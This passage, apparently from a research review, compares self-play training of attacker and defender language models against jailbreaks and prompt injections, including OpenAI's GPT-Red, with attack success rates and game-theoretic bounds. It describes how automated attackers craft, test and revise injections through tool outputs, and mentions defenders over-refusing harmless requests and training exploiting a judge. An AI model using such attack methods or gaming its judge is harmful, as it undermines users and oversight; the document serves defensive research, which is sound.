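| Attack | Self-RedTeam → AdvGame | Self-RedTeam → MAGIC |
|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 37.2 → 7.2 | 31.9 → 25.3 |
| TAP | 40.3 → 10.0 | 40.0 → 35.6 |
| GCG | 23.4 → 25.3 | 22.5 → 11.3 |

AdvGame has a large advantage against the readable attacks it was designed for but none against GCG. MAGIC has a small advantage against the readable attacks and a larger one against GCG. MAGIC's lead over Self-RedTeam is much smaller here than on the fixed HarmBench prompts, where Wen and colleagues report 5.5% for MAGIC and 23.7% for Self-RedTeam.

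Part of that difference may come from the judge. MAGIC's fixed tests used Qwen3Guard, the same judge that had supplied its training rewards, while the adaptive tests used GPT-4o. On undisguised HarmBench requests, the original model failed about 25% of the time as scored by either judge. MAGIC's defender failed on 1.9% as scored by Qwen3Guard and 13.4% as scored by GPT-4o. Training that exploited the judge would produce such a gap. However, Self-RedTeam was trained with a different judge, WildGuard, and its figures differ in the same way (4.7% and 19.4%), so other differences between the two test setups probably contribute too.

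On Qwen2.5-7B, Self-RedTeam and MAGIC gave only modest protection against attackers who spread a harmful request over a conversation. Wen and colleagues tested them with X-Teaming, an automated attack of this kind, and counted an attack as successful if any of ten strategies worked. X-Teaming succeeded on 94.9% of requests against the original model, 89.9% against the model trained with Self-RedTeam and 85.4% against the one trained with MAGIC. In their own tests, Liu and colleagues found a similar reduction on this model, from 88% to 80%, but a larger one on the 3-billion-parameter Qwen, from 88% to 62%. Ma and colleagues, who train their defender on conversations, report that the extra turns made it safer.

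### Does the attacker need to learn?

The benefit of co-training is an argument for solving a game only if it comes from having an attacker that adapts to the defender. The defender may instead benefit from training on disguised prompts of any kind.

Liu and colleagues compare self-play with training the defender alone, each with and without an auxiliary objective. Under that objective, the model also trains on 30,000 ordinary answers, mostly to keep its conversational quality. The table gives the percentage of disguised harmful WildJailbreak prompts that succeeded.

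| Model | Before training | Defender alone | Self-play | Defender alone, with auxiliary | Self-play, with auxiliary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 86.6 | 68.1 | 51.0 | 65.5 | 53.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 86.4 | 59.4 | 31.8 | 56.6 | 48.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 74.2 | 51.4 | 27.2 | 50.5 | 37.2 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 67.5 | 34.5 | 14.0 | 25.9 | 21.4 |

Self-play is better in every row, but the auxiliary objective narrows the difference. The recommended version includes that objective, and with it self-play has no advantage on disguised HarmBench prompts for Qwen2.5-7B (16.1% versus 15.9%) or Llama (14.4% versus 13.7%).

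This comparison does not isolate the effect of an adaptive attacker. Liu and colleagues describe their baseline as training on static attacks, but their description of the data implies that the defender trained alone saw only plain requests. The self-play defender also saw disguised requests, and self-play produced 50% more training samples. A fairer baseline would train the defender against an attacker that rewrites requests but is never updated.

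Paulus and colleagues ran this test. Their fixed attacker learned only to write in the required format and got no better at jailbreaking. The results for Qwen2.5-7B were:

| | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 31.6 | 69.6 | 36.3 |
| AdvGame, fixed attacker | 5.1 | 16.6 | 15.0 |
| AdvGame, learning attacker | 4.7 | 8.5 | 10.3 |

Most of the improvement therefore came without the attacker learning. Letting it learn halved the attack success rate on WildJailbreak, lowered it by about a third on DAN and barely changed it on HarmBench. The training requests also come from WildJailbreak, so the largest gain was on the test most similar to the training data. The defender's general usefulness was about the same whether or not the attacker learned.

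Wen and colleagues, by contrast, found that a learning attacker made the defender less safe by one measure but more useful. In full MAGIC, where the attacker learns too, the defender let through 19.8% of disguised harmful WildJailbreak prompts, compared with 12.7% when trained against a fixed attacker. But it answered 96.8% of disguised harmless requests instead of 91.6%, and scored 33.2% instead of 23.5% on AlpacaEval 2, a test of following instructions. The defender may have become more useful because a better attacker also disguises harmless requests more convincingly, which teaches the defender not to refuse everything that looks like a jailbreak.

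Both studies support using some kind of attacker. When Wen and colleagues trained the defender without one, it also let through 12.7% of the harmful prompts, but it answered only 49.6% of the disguised harmless ones. The benefit of letting the attacker learn is less certain, and each result comes from a single 7-billion-parameter model.

The evidence is clearer for the attacker. When Liu and colleagues trained it against a fixed defender, 86.3% of its attacks used a single tactic, while under self-play no tactic accounted for more than 30%. They describe the narrowing as overfitting. Game theory also predicts this, because some pure strategy is always a best response to a fixed opponent, and a player has a reason to keep mixing strategies only if its opponent adapts. A narrow attacker could still work well against the defender it faces, but its attacks would be poor training data for the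 next defender.

### One model or two?

Liu and colleagues use one model for both roles for efficiency. Self-play took 44–48% longer than training the defender alone but needed no extra graphics memory. With the auxiliary objective, both methods took about the same time, roughly three and a half hours for Llama on four processors.

Paulus and colleagues object to sharing weights between the attacker and defender because their goals are opposed. The defender's training may teach the attacker to refuse to write attacks, and a model that can write harmful attacks when prompted will, they argue, be an unsafe defender. Wen and colleagues similarly argue that the two roles produce conflicting updates. Separate models also let a developer prepare the attacker differently. Ordinary Llama often refuses to write attacks, so Paulus and colleagues start from a version without its safety training, and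 Wen and colleagues first train their attacker on examples of rewriting.

Sharing weights also complicates the theory. At an equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing its strategy alone, but with shared weights, an update that improves the attacks can also change the defence. A large enough model might learn to play the two roles separately, since each has its own instructions. Liu and colleagues' results suggest that sharing does not prevent learning. For example, their Llama model fell from 67.5% to 21.4% on WildJailbreak.

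The two systems with separate models report better safety than Self-RedTeam, but both differ from it in more than whether the attacker and defender share weights. AdvGame also uses different rewards, preference losses, a larger judge and much more computation. Each of its runs could use 16 processors for up to 48 hours, while Self-RedTeam used four of the same type for two to four hours. The GRPO version of AdvGame is closer to Self-RedTeam in method and has a smaller lead. On Qwen, it let through 22.3% of harmful WildJailbreak prompts, compared with 41.1% for Self-RedTeam, but the two were close on HarmBench (14.9% and 16.8%).

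The better safety scores do not settle whether the game should be zero-sum either. Paulus and colleagues abandoned opposite rewards because an attacker could win by making the model produce gibberish. MAGIC keeps them, except in the format term, and still did better than Self-RedTeam in Wen and colleagues' tests, so opposite rewards do not rule out good results. However, MAGIC lacks a reward or check for preserving the meaning of the original request, which both of the other systems have. Its refusal reward depends on whether the original request was harmful, so an attacker can gain by turning a harmful request into a harmless one, which the defender then loses points for answering. This may happen in practice, since even with a reward for preserving meaning, Liu and colleagues' attacker kept the intended classification only about 60% of the time when it trained against a fixed defender.

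### At the same time or in turns?

Paulus and colleagues argue that training the players in turns is inefficient and can be unstable, and that updating both together lets each adapt to the other's current abilities. Wen and colleagues prefer training in turns because the real interaction is sequential. Holding one player fixed lets the other get closer to a best response.

The theory partly supports both longer and shorter turns. Most of the convergence theorems assume good responses, which favours longer turns. But alternating best response cycles because each player responds accurately to only the latest opponent, and in Balcan and colleagues' experiment on handwritten digits, longer training in each round made the classifier less robust. The Red Teaming Game avoids this conflict by combining long training with a stored population, but this requires keeping and testing many models.

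No experiment in these papers trains the same system both ways. The closest evidence is Paulus and colleagues' comparison with LifelongSA, a system that alternates between the players for two iterations and retrains its defender from scratch each time. WildJailbreak attacks succeeded 0.1% of the time against LifelongSA and 6.4% against AdvGame on a similar Llama model. However, LifelongSA answered only 11.2% of disguised harmless requests, while AdvGame answered 69.9%. MAGIC also trains in turns and answered 96.8% of such requests on Llama, so taking turns alone does not cause such heavy refusal.

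### What happens to ordinary requests

Most of the Qwen defenders remained useful. Before training, the 7-billion-parameter model answered almost all harmless WildJailbreak requests disguised as attacks. After training, it answered 97.9% under Self-RedTeam, 96.8% under MAGIC and 94.4% under AdvGame, by each paper's own measurement. The larger Qwen model lost more under MAGIC, with its AlpacaEval 2 score falling from 38.1% to 31.0%.

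Models trained with Self-RedTeam need its auxiliary objective to stay useful. For Qwen2.5-14B, self-play alone cut the AlpacaEval 2 score from 36.9% to 21.0%, and adding the objective raised it to 38.1%. But the objective also raised the share of harmful WildJailbreak prompts that succeeded from 27.2% to 37.2%. Ma and colleagues also found that training made their defender safer but less helpful, although longer conversations reduced the loss of helpfulness.

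Llama models are more prone to refusing harmless requests. Liu and colleagues report that their Llama defender answered 93.6% of disguised harmless requests. When Paulus and colleagues trained Llama with the same public code, it answered 72.8%, and its AlpacaEval 2 score fell from 29.9% to 13.1%. Liu and colleagues' version without the auxiliary objective shows a similar pattern, so a difference in settings may explain the discrepancy.

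Private reasoning also affects how often the defender refuses harmless requests. In Self-RedTeam, both players write out their reasoning, hidden from the opponent, before they act. Without this step, the Llama defender answered only 52.8% of disguised harmless requests, but the step made little difference on Qwen2.5-7B. When Wen and colleagues added this reasoning to MAGIC's defender on Qwen2.5-7B, the share of plain harmless requests the defender answered fell from 94.5% to 70.0%, so they require reasoning only from the attacker.

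AdvGame's Llama defender shows that one test of over-refusal is not enough. It answered slightly more of the harmless requests in XSTest, which contain alarming words (88.0%, up from 84.4%), but far fewer of the harmless requests in WildJailbreak, which are written like jailbreaks (69.9%, down from 98.8%). Paulus and colleagues think the second score fell because the Llama attacker was too weak to write varied harmless prompts that resemble jailbreaks. MAGIC's results fit this explanation. Wen and colleagues trained their attacker before the game on 20,000 harmless requests that a stronger model had disguised, and their Llama defender kept answering nearly all such requests.

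## What did self-play achieve on a production model?

OpenAI ran the largest published test of self-play against prompt attacks. It trained an attacker, GPT-Red, and then used it to make GPT-5.6 (released in July 2026) more robust. By OpenAI's own measurements, GPT-5.6 resists prompt injections much better than the company's earlier models. Attacks collected by an outside firm still succeed against it fairly often.

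GPT-Red started from the weights of GPT-5.5, OpenAI's best model at the time. Wallace and colleagues don't say exactly how much computation they used to train it, but it was roughly as much as OpenAI uses for the reinforcement learning of a production GPT-5 model. They call it the largest documented safety training run. AdvGame, one of the smaller co-training systems, used at most 16 processors for two days.

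### What GPT-Red may change

GPT-Red mainly attacks agents, which are language models that use tools such as web search, e-mail or a terminal. In an indirect prompt injection, the attack is in a tool's output or a file. OpenAI also trains on direct prompt injections, in which a user tries to override the developer's instructions, and to a lesser extent on jailbreaks.

For an indirect attack, GPT-Red can change one tool response or a few files that the defender will read, but not privileged files such as the user's standing instructions to the agent. It usually sees the user's latest message and the content it will replace. It can test drafts on the defender a limited number of times. After a test, it sometimes sees everything the defender did and often sees the defender's token probabilities. An outside attacker would usually have less of this information.

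Each round of training has five steps:

1. The training program picks a task, a defender, a harmful goal and the place where the attack will go.
2. GPT-Red drafts attacks, tests them on the defender and submits one. Only the submitted attack counts.
3. Automatic checks reject any attack that breaks the rules, and GPT-Red then gets a reward of zero.
4. The program inserts a valid attack, and the defender continues its task from that point.
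5. The program computes a reward for each player and updates both by reinforcement learning.

The checks in step 3 use both ordinary code and language models. They can require, for example, that an attack fits the format of a real tool response or stays below a certain length. Without them, GPT-Red could win by altering parts of the task that no real attacker controls, and the defender would train against attacks that never occur. For jailbreaks, the checks also reject any prompt that already contains the forbidden content, because the defender's answer would then give the attacker nothing new. Since the checks determine which attacks are in the game, even an exact equilibrium would provide no information about the attacks they exclude.

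### Rewards that do not add up to zero

In the indirect attacks, GPT-Red earns a reward when a valid attack achieves its goal. The defender earns a reward only if it both resists the attack and finishes the user's task. If each reward is either 1 or 0, the two add up to 1 unless the attack fails and the defender also fails to finish the task, in which case both players get 0.

This exception addresses two problems in the smaller systems. A defender that refuses everything earns no reward, so refusal is no longer an easy way to be safe. An attacker that merely makes the defender produce gibberish also earns no reward, which answers Paulus and colleagues' objection to zero-sum training. However, the minimax theorem no longer applies, so a defender at an equilibrium of this game could still do badly against someone whose only aim is to stop the agent from working.

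The other environments are closer to zero-sum. For direct prompt injections, a program checks whether the defender broke its instructions and often rewards the two players symmetrically. For jailbreaks, a judge scores how close the response is to the most harmful answer possible. GPT-Red tries to raise this score and the defender tries to lower it.

### Did the players go round in circles?

Wallace and colleagues studied the training dynamics in separate, controlled runs with direct prompt injections and a smaller GPT-5 model as the defender. The attack success rate rose each time the attacker found a new approach that worked, then fell as the defender learned to stop it. The researchers describe these dynamics as healthy.

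Attack success rates can rise and fall whether training is making progress or only cycling. In the small game where attack X succeeds only against defence A (with probability 0.6) and attack Y only against defence B (with probability 0.3), alternating best response repeats the success rates 0.6, 0, 0.3, 0 indefinitely.

In a second, more informative experiment, Wallace and colleagues saved versions of the attacker and defender during training and tested them against each other. Later attackers did better than earlier ones against nearly every defender, old or new. Pure cycling would not produce this result, because an attacker that had moved on to Y would fail against A.

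The result may be partly due to the attacker learning how to search, as well as which attacks to use. An attacker that can test drafts could follow the rule "try X and Y, then send whichever works". It would do well against both defenses A and B even if the defender had switched between them a hundred times. The defender can't use such a rule because it has to meet every attack with the same weights. The best evidence against cycling by the defender is that its average robustness on held-out tests rose almost steadily throughout training.

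The same runs help answer whether the attacker needs to learn at all, which the smaller systems left open. Wallace and colleagues trained the defender against three opponents: a fixed attacker, a fixed attacker that could test its drafts, and an attacker trained by self-play. The defender improved fastest and became most robust against the self-play attacker. Paulus and colleagues had found that a fixed attacker gave most of the benefit in AdvGame, but their attacker could not test its drafts and had far less training.

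### Why these results do not measure the duality gap

The attack success rate during training is the payoff when the current attacker plays the current defender. It does not determine the duality gap, which depends on how much each player could gain by switching to a best response. In the game with A and B, the success rate is 0.2 at the equilibrium, where the gap is zero. The success rate is also 0.2 if the defender plays its equilibrium mixture while the attacker always sends X, but the gap is then 0.2, because the defender could switch to B and stop every attack.

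A developer could estimate a lower bound on the gap by freezing each player at the end of training and training a new opponent against it. Wallace and colleagues did something similar for one side by training attackers against a fixed defender. These attackers did better against that defender than self-play attackers did, but worse against others. So the self-play attacker probably could have gained by switching to a best response. The paper gives no figures for this experiment, so a developer can't calculate a bound from it. Even with figures, the developer would first have to choose one payoff for both players, because the gap is defined for zero-sum games.

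### Several defenders at once

In early experiments by Wallace and colleagues, an attacker trained against a single defender often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Training against many defenders, especially ones robust to different kinds of attack, kept its attacks more varied. In one run, they used nine frozen defenders and tested the attacks found against each one on the other eight. The attacks often worked on only some of the others, so the attacker had been adapting to the weaknesses of particular defenders.

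Liu and colleagues saw a similar narrowing of attacks against a fixed defender. Adding defenders does not necessarily prevent it. If an attacker faces defenders A and B equally often and can't tell which one it is facing, it should always send attack X, which succeeds 30% of the time on average, compared with 15% for attack Y. If it can test drafts first, it should send X to A and Y to B, which keeps both attacks in the training data. Rewarding variety seems to require both several defenders and test queries.

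A population used this way differs from the mixtures in fictitious play. A mixture protects the defender only if the attacker can't identify which option it faces, and GPT-Red can. Against an equal mixture of A and B, an attacker that identifies the defender first succeeds 45% of the time instead of 30%. The population therefore improves the attacker and the data it produces, but OpenAI finally deploys a single model, which gets no protection from mixing.

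The defender population for GPT-Red itself included OpenAI's past models up to GPT-5.5. This resembles the stored policies in PSRO, which trains each new policy against a mixture of earlier ones. However, Wallace and colleagues don't describe filling in a payoff table and solving it to decide how often each defender should appear.

### How strong is the attacker?

Any defender looks good against a weak attacker, so the results for GPT-5.6 depend on how close GPT-Red comes to a perfect attack finder. OpenAI tested GPT-Red on scenarios it had not trained on, from a public competition described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026). The competition's organisers came from the security firm Gray Swan, several AI companies, and the British and American governments' AI security institutes. In its post announcing GPT-Red, OpenAI reports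 that the attacker succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for the human competitors.

Some of this advantage comes from testing drafts. GPT-5.5 did about as well as the humans when it could not test its attacks, and much better when it could. Wallace and colleagues also warn that GPT-Red is not better than people in every respect, since people may think of scenarios or kinds of attack that it never considers.

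Two further tests suggest that GPT-Red learned a general skill from the training. On ten held-out data-theft tasks against a coding agent, GPT-5.5 and GPT-Red made similar progress on the easy tasks, but only GPT-Red kept finding successful attacks on the hard ones. After practising on a simulation, GPT-Red also attacked a live agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office and achieved all three of its goals, including cutting the price of an expensive item to 50 cents.

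### From GPT-Red to GPT-5.6

GPT-5.6 did not take part in GPT-Red's self-play. OpenAI finished training the attacker first, then included its attacks alongside ordinary tasks in GPT-5.6's reinforcement learning. This last stage was much like training a model on a known list of attacks.

Over several releases, the process looks more like a slow game. Each new attacker trains against many past models, as in fictitious play. Each new model then trains on the latest attacker's attacks, which is closer to alternating best response unless OpenAI keeps older attacks in the training data.

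Wallace and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 against indirect prompt injections in three ways:

| Test | Source of the attacks | Do they adapt to GPT-5.6? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out attacks, data sets and domains | GPT-Red, selected from attacks that had worked before | no | model resists more than 50%, and up to 89% |
| Automated exercise on the competition scenarios | GPT-Red | yes | fewer than 4% of attempts succeed |
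| Attacks from the 2025 competition | people | no | none succeed |

For the first test, Wallace and colleagues measured how often each of GPT-Red's attacks succeeded against a defender, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half, and kept the stronger half for testing. They also held out one data set from each domain, such as web search, and the whole domain of agentic coding. Attackers succeed much more often here than in the automated exercise because the tests contain only attacks that had already proved effective. They add that errors in labelling and scoring keep any model from reaching 100% on some tests.

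The grader originally recorded one success among the human attacks, but a person who inspected it found that the grader was wrong. Perfect robustness to these attacks is less impressive than it sounds, because the competitors wrote them for earlier models and could not revise them when they failed. When GPT-Red attacked GPT-5.6 in the same kind of scenarios and could revise its attempts, just under 4% succeeded. Replaying old attacks measures how the model does against one fixed strategy, while an adaptive attacker tries to find the worst case.

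The adaptive test is also limited because its attacker was GPT-Red, whose attacks GPT-5.6 had trained on. Although the scenarios were new, the attacker's usual methods were familiar from training, so a different attacker of equal strength might succeed more often.

### What 4% means

The post's 84% for GPT-5.1 and the later figure of less than 4% for GPT-5.6 are not comparable. The 84% is the share of scenarios in which GPT-Red found a successful attack. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) defines the rate as successful attacks divided by GPT-Red's queries to the defender. An attacker that failed 24 times in a scenario and then succeeded would score 100% on the GPT-5.1 measure and 4% on the GPT-5.6 measure.

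TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives the exact rates for the three GPT-5.6 models, from largest to smallest, as 3.77% for Sol, 3.32% for Terra and 2.94% for Luna. Direct prompt injections succeeded against Sol about 0.05% of the time.

How quickly such a rate adds up over repeated attempts depends on whether the successes are spread out or concentrated in a few vulnerable scenarios. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that on a Gray Swan benchmark, a single strong attack on Anthropic's model succeeded 4.7% of the time, and the chance of at least one success rose to 33.6% with ten attempts and 63% with a hundred. Persistence helped the attacker a great deal, but if every attempt had been an independent draw with the same chance, the figure for a hundred attempts would have been 99%.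 The benchmark and the attacker were different from OpenAI's, so these numbers are only a rough guide to GPT-5.6.

OpenAI's exercise may also overstate the risk in one respect, because it tested the model without the filters and other safeguards used in real products.

### How much of the gain is due to GPT-Red?

OpenAI compares GPT-5.6 with earlier releases, which differ from it in many ways besides training on GPT-Red's attacks. It has not reported results for a version of GPT-5.6 trained without those attacks, which would be the cleanest comparison. The controlled runs with a smaller model support the method, but they covered only direct prompt injections.

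Results on older tests with known attacks are mixed. For attacks delivered through connected services such as e-mail, the share resisted rose from 64.9% for GPT-5.1 to 97.1% for GPT-5.2, long before GPT-Red was complete. Earlier versions of the attacker may have contributed, but OpenAI's paper dates their first use to GPT-5.2, while its post dates it to GPT-5.3. For stronger attacks through search results and function calls, the larger gain came later, from 69.7% for GPT-5.4 to 91.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

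By contrast, OpenAI found GPT-5.6 Sol about as robust to jailbreaks as GPT-5.5 in tests with attackers that adapt over a conversation. Wallace and colleagues say that GPT-Red had less training on jailbreaks, on conversations with several turns and on images. Robustness therefore improved most where GPT-Red had trained most, as one would expect if its attacks caused the improvement. This pattern also suggests that robustness to prompt injections does not generalize very far to other kinds of attack.

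A model can also become more robust by refusing more or doing less. OpenAI says in the post that it tested for needless refusals and that GPT-5.6's normal capabilities were unaffected, but gives no figures.

### Outside attacks and later models

OpenAI keeps GPT-Red internal so that attackers can't use it, which also means that nobody else can repeat these tests. The best outside evidence uses attacks from Gray Swan's public competitions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports results on 1,810 of them, collected in early 2026, before GPT-5.6 came out. They cover coding, computer use and other tools. The estimated chance of at least one success within 15 attempts per scenario was 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. The same model had resisted every replayed attack from the 2025 competition, an older and narrower collection of human attacks.

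GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026 after further training of the same kind, did better, with a figure of 8.5% on the Gray Swan attacks. In OpenAI's own adaptive tests, Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect attacks, up from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 99.99% of direct prompt injections.

The improvement looks much larger in OpenAI's tests than in Gray Swan's. The internal failure rate fell from 3.77% to 0.21%, a factor of 18. If attempts were independent, the same reduction on Gray Swan's attacks would have brought 27.0% down to about 1.7%. This calculation is crude, because the two tests use different scenarios and attempts are not really independent. But a model that trains against one family of attackers could well improve more against that family than against other attacks. OpenAI describes the version of Astra in the Gray Swan test as "safeguards-enabled", so the safeguards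 may account for part of the gain there.

OpenAI's changes to its jailbreak tests address this concern. Half the prompts in the fixed jailbreak tests for Astra came from an attacker that had supplied no training data. The adaptive attackers in the conversation tests were also held out and, according to OpenAI, quite different from those used in training. Astra outperformed earlier models on both kinds of test, which is better evidence of general robustness than a test with an attacker used in training. However, the attackers and judges were still OpenAI's own.

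Anthropic's models reached lower attack success rates on Gray Swan's attacks without GPT-Red. The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) reports that, across 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios, at least one of 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Claude Opus 5 and 20.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's 8.5% isn't directly comparable to the 2.0% because it comes from a larger set of attacks, on which Sol also scored worse. We can't tell from this comparison which training method is better, since the companies' models differ in many other ways, but it shows that large-scale self-play with GPT-Red is not the only way to reach this level of robustness.

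Safeguards around the model can matter as much as its training. In Anthropic's tests of Opus 5 as a browser agent, attacks succeeded 3.70% of the time against the model alone. None succeeded in 129 scenarios when one safeguard scanned what the model read and another reviewed risky actions before they ran.

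## What does an approximate equilibrium promise for a deployed model?

An attack success rate, such as OpenAI's figure of under 4% for GPT-5.6, describes only the attacks that someone tried. A small duality gap would support a stronger claim because it accounts for every prompt in the game, including those that never appeared in training.

Suppose that the defender's mixed strategy $x$ and the attacker's mixed strategy $y$ have a duality gap of $g$. Since the gap is never smaller than the defender's excess over the value of the game, $v$,

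$$\max_a M(x,a)\;\le\;v+g.$$

Every prompt therefore succeeds against the defender's mixed strategy with probability at most $v+g$. An ε-equilibrium can have a gap of up to 2ε, so the bound becomes $v+2\varepsilon$.

In the game with defences A and B, attack X succeeds with probability 0.6 against A and never against B, while attack Y succeeds with probability 0.3 against B and never against A. The value of the game is 0.2. After 100 rounds of fictitious play, the gap is 0.027, so neither attack can succeed more than 22.7% of the time against the average defence. The better attack succeeds 21.3% of the time.

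The bound is relative to $v$, which the developer usually doesn't know. If the value is 0.6, the best attack succeeds 60% of the time even when the gap is zero. The gap is also an absolute difference, so it is a coarse measure when good defences exist. If the best mixture would limit every attack to a 0.01% success rate, a gap of 0.01 still allows an attack that succeeds about a hundred times as often.

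The bound is more useful when a convergence theorem limits the gap in advance, because a developer who calculates the gap by finding the best attack already knows the worst case and doesn't need the bound. For example, with 1,000 fixed defences and a perfect attack finder, about 350 rounds of multiplicative weights guarantee a gap of at most 0.1, without anyone having to check each of the $10^{94}$ prompts. An imperfect attack finder adds its own error to the 0.1.

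### Repeated attempts

The bound applies to a single attempt. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in $N$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^N.$$

With $p=0.01$, this is 63% after 100 attempts. If the developer draws a new defence for every attempt, the formula also bounds the success probability of an attacker who learns from failures, because each attempt succeeds with probability at most $p$ regardless of earlier results.

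To keep the chance of any success in 100 attempts below 5%, the developer needs $p$ to be about 0.05% or less. If the value of the game is zero, the gap can be as large as this limit. With 1,000 defences and a perfect attack finder, multiplicative weights guarantee a gap of 1% after about 35,000 rounds and a gap of 0.05% after about 13 million. The number of rounds grows with the square of the number of attempts the developer wants to withstand.

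### The average defence and the last model

Developers normally release the last model they trained, but the guarantees for fictitious play and no-regret methods cover only the average of all past defences. In round 100 of the fictitious play example, the defender plays A, so releasing the latest model would give a worst case of 0.6, compared with 0.213 for the average.

The direct remedy is to keep all the models and draw one at random for each attempt, which is expensive for large models. Another is to use a method whose current strategies approach an equilibrium. *ApproxED* (Martin and Sandholm, 2025) cites a proof that the extragradient method does this in convex–concave games. In this method, each player takes a trial step, computes its gradient there, and uses that gradient to update its original position. Training a neural network's weights is not a convex–concave problem, so the proof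 does not apply to it. When the equilibrium is mixed, as it is with A and B, the current strategy is also a mixture, so the developer still has to randomise.

A third possibility is to train one model to imitate the mixture. Because a language model samples its responses, it could respond like A a third of the time and like B otherwise. A perfect imitation would have the same success probabilities as the mixture on any single attempt. But the developer can check the imitation only on the prompts it tries, so it loses the guarantee for unseen prompts.

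### A fresh draw or a single draw

If the developer does keep the mixture, it can draw a new defence for every attempt, or draw once and use that defence from then on. The table shows the attacker's chance of at least one success when the developer draws A with probability 1/3 and B with probability 2/3, and the attacker sees only whether each attempt succeeds.

| Attempts | Fresh draw each time | Single draw, attacker repeats one attack | Single draw, attacker varies its attacks |
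|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.72 |
| 10 | 0.89 | 0.65 | 0.92 |

If the developer draws a defence once and keeps it, an attacker who always sends Y cannot succeed when the draw was A, so its chance of success never rises above two thirds. If the developer draws again for each attempt, the same attacker eventually meets B and succeeds. Against a single draw, an attacker does better by sending both X and Y, because some of its attempts will suit whichever defence was drawn. It does better still if other responses reveal which defence that was.

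Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, study an attacker who submits the same input repeatedly, and call the advantage this gives the "Nag Factor". If a randomised image classifier labels an altered image correctly with probability $p$, it labels that image correctly on all $N$ submissions with probability $p^N$. A classifier with fixed randomness gives the same answer every time, so the attacker gains nothing by repeating. They conclude that a randomised classifier is always more vulnerable to such an attacker. This is true on average, but a classifier with fixed randomness can get a particular image wrong, and it then fails on every submission of that image.

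Randomised smoothing is a defence that adds random noise to many copies of an image and takes a majority vote on the label. In one test, even with 100 copies per vote, it became less accurate than a version with fixed noise as the attacker resubmitted the same images.

Other experiments by Lucas and colleagues show that drawing a defence's randomness once and keeping it fixed can weaken the defence. They tested DiffPure, which adds noise to an image and then uses a second model to remove it, along with any changes the attacker made. Against an attacker who could optimise each image for the defence, DiffPure was right 88% of the time with fresh noise but only 67% with one fixed noise pattern. Alternating between two patterns raised this to 83%, and three were enough to match the original. Lucas and colleagues emphasise how little randomness the defence needed. People who attack language models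 can both resend a prompt to get a new draw and revise it to beat a fixed one, so neither fresh draws nor a single fixed draw is safer in general.

### When does a mixture of classifiers help?

*Randomization matters* (Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues, 2020) gave an early theoretical case for randomised defences. In its game, a defender chooses an image classifier and an attacker may change each image slightly, for a small penalty. The paper proves that this game has no equilibrium in pure strategies. It also proves that any single classifier can be improved on by mixing it with the best response to the attack on it, while keeping most of the weight on the original. In the paper's illustration, the attacker can fool the original classifier on 8 items, an adversarially trained one on 7, and the mixture on 6.5 on average.

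Their proof assumes that the attacker does not randomise. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues, 2021) lets both players randomise and shows the benefit with an example of points on a line. Half the items belong to a first class and sit at 0, and the other half belong to a second class and are split between −1 and +1. The attacker may move any item by up to 1. One classifier assigns everything well to the left of 0 to the second class and everything else to the first. Another assigns everything well to the right of 0 to the second class and everything else to the first. Under attack, either classifier used alone gets every item wrong.

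Choosing between the two classifiers by coin flip gives an error rate of only 75%. The attacker can still move the outer items to 0, where both classifiers fail. But it has to guess whether to move the items at 0 left or right, and it guesses correctly half the time. Meunier and colleagues also prove that if the loss is bounded and meets a mild continuity condition, the minimax equality holds for this kind of game even with infinitely many classifiers, so approximate equilibria always exist.

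The practical gain was small. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the mixtures were just over one percentage point more accurate on attacked images than a single adversarially trained model. Training a mixture of two models took about four times as long.

Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, explain when such gains are possible. Let $\eta_1$ and $\eta_2$ be the error rates of two classifiers under attack. Let $P$ be the share of inputs on which the attacker can fool either classifier but has no single change that fools both. Mixing beats the better classifier exactly when

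$$P>|\eta_1-\eta_2|.$$

The best mixture is then half and half, with an error rate of $\tfrac12(\eta_1+\eta_2-P)$. If each classifier fails on 50% of inputs under attack and $P$ is 20%, mixing lowers the error rate to 40%. If the second classifier fails on 70%, mixing doesn't help. (The best mixture of A and B is not half and half because X and Y succeed only some of the time.)

Dbouk and Shanbhag add that $P$ is rarely large in practice, because changes that fool one image classifier often fool another. Mixing might help more with language models, since the attacks that Wallace and colleagues found against one of nine defenders often failed against some of the others. But each of those attacks targeted a single defender, and an attacker facing a mixture would look for prompts that beat several at once.

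### Turning a mixture into a fixed vote

A developer can also combine defences into a deterministic classifier instead of a mixture. *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues, 2023) describes when a mixture outperforms its members, and when a deterministic classifier does at least as well as the mixture. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) gives a way to build a deterministic classifier. The developer draws $t$ copies of a randomised classifier in advance, fixes their randomness, and takes a majority vote. The required $t$ grows only with the logarithm of the number of possible attacks.

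This is because a vote makes rare failures much rarer. Suppose that every attack gets past a randomly drawn filter at most 20% of the time. By a standard bound, the chance that a given attack gets past at least half of $t$ independently drawn filters is at most $e^{-0.18t}$. With 1,250 filters, the expected number of the $10^{94}$ prompts that beat the vote is about 0.0002, so almost certainly none does, in which case repeated attempts don't help the attacker. The vote can improve on the value of the original game because it was not among the defences available in that game.

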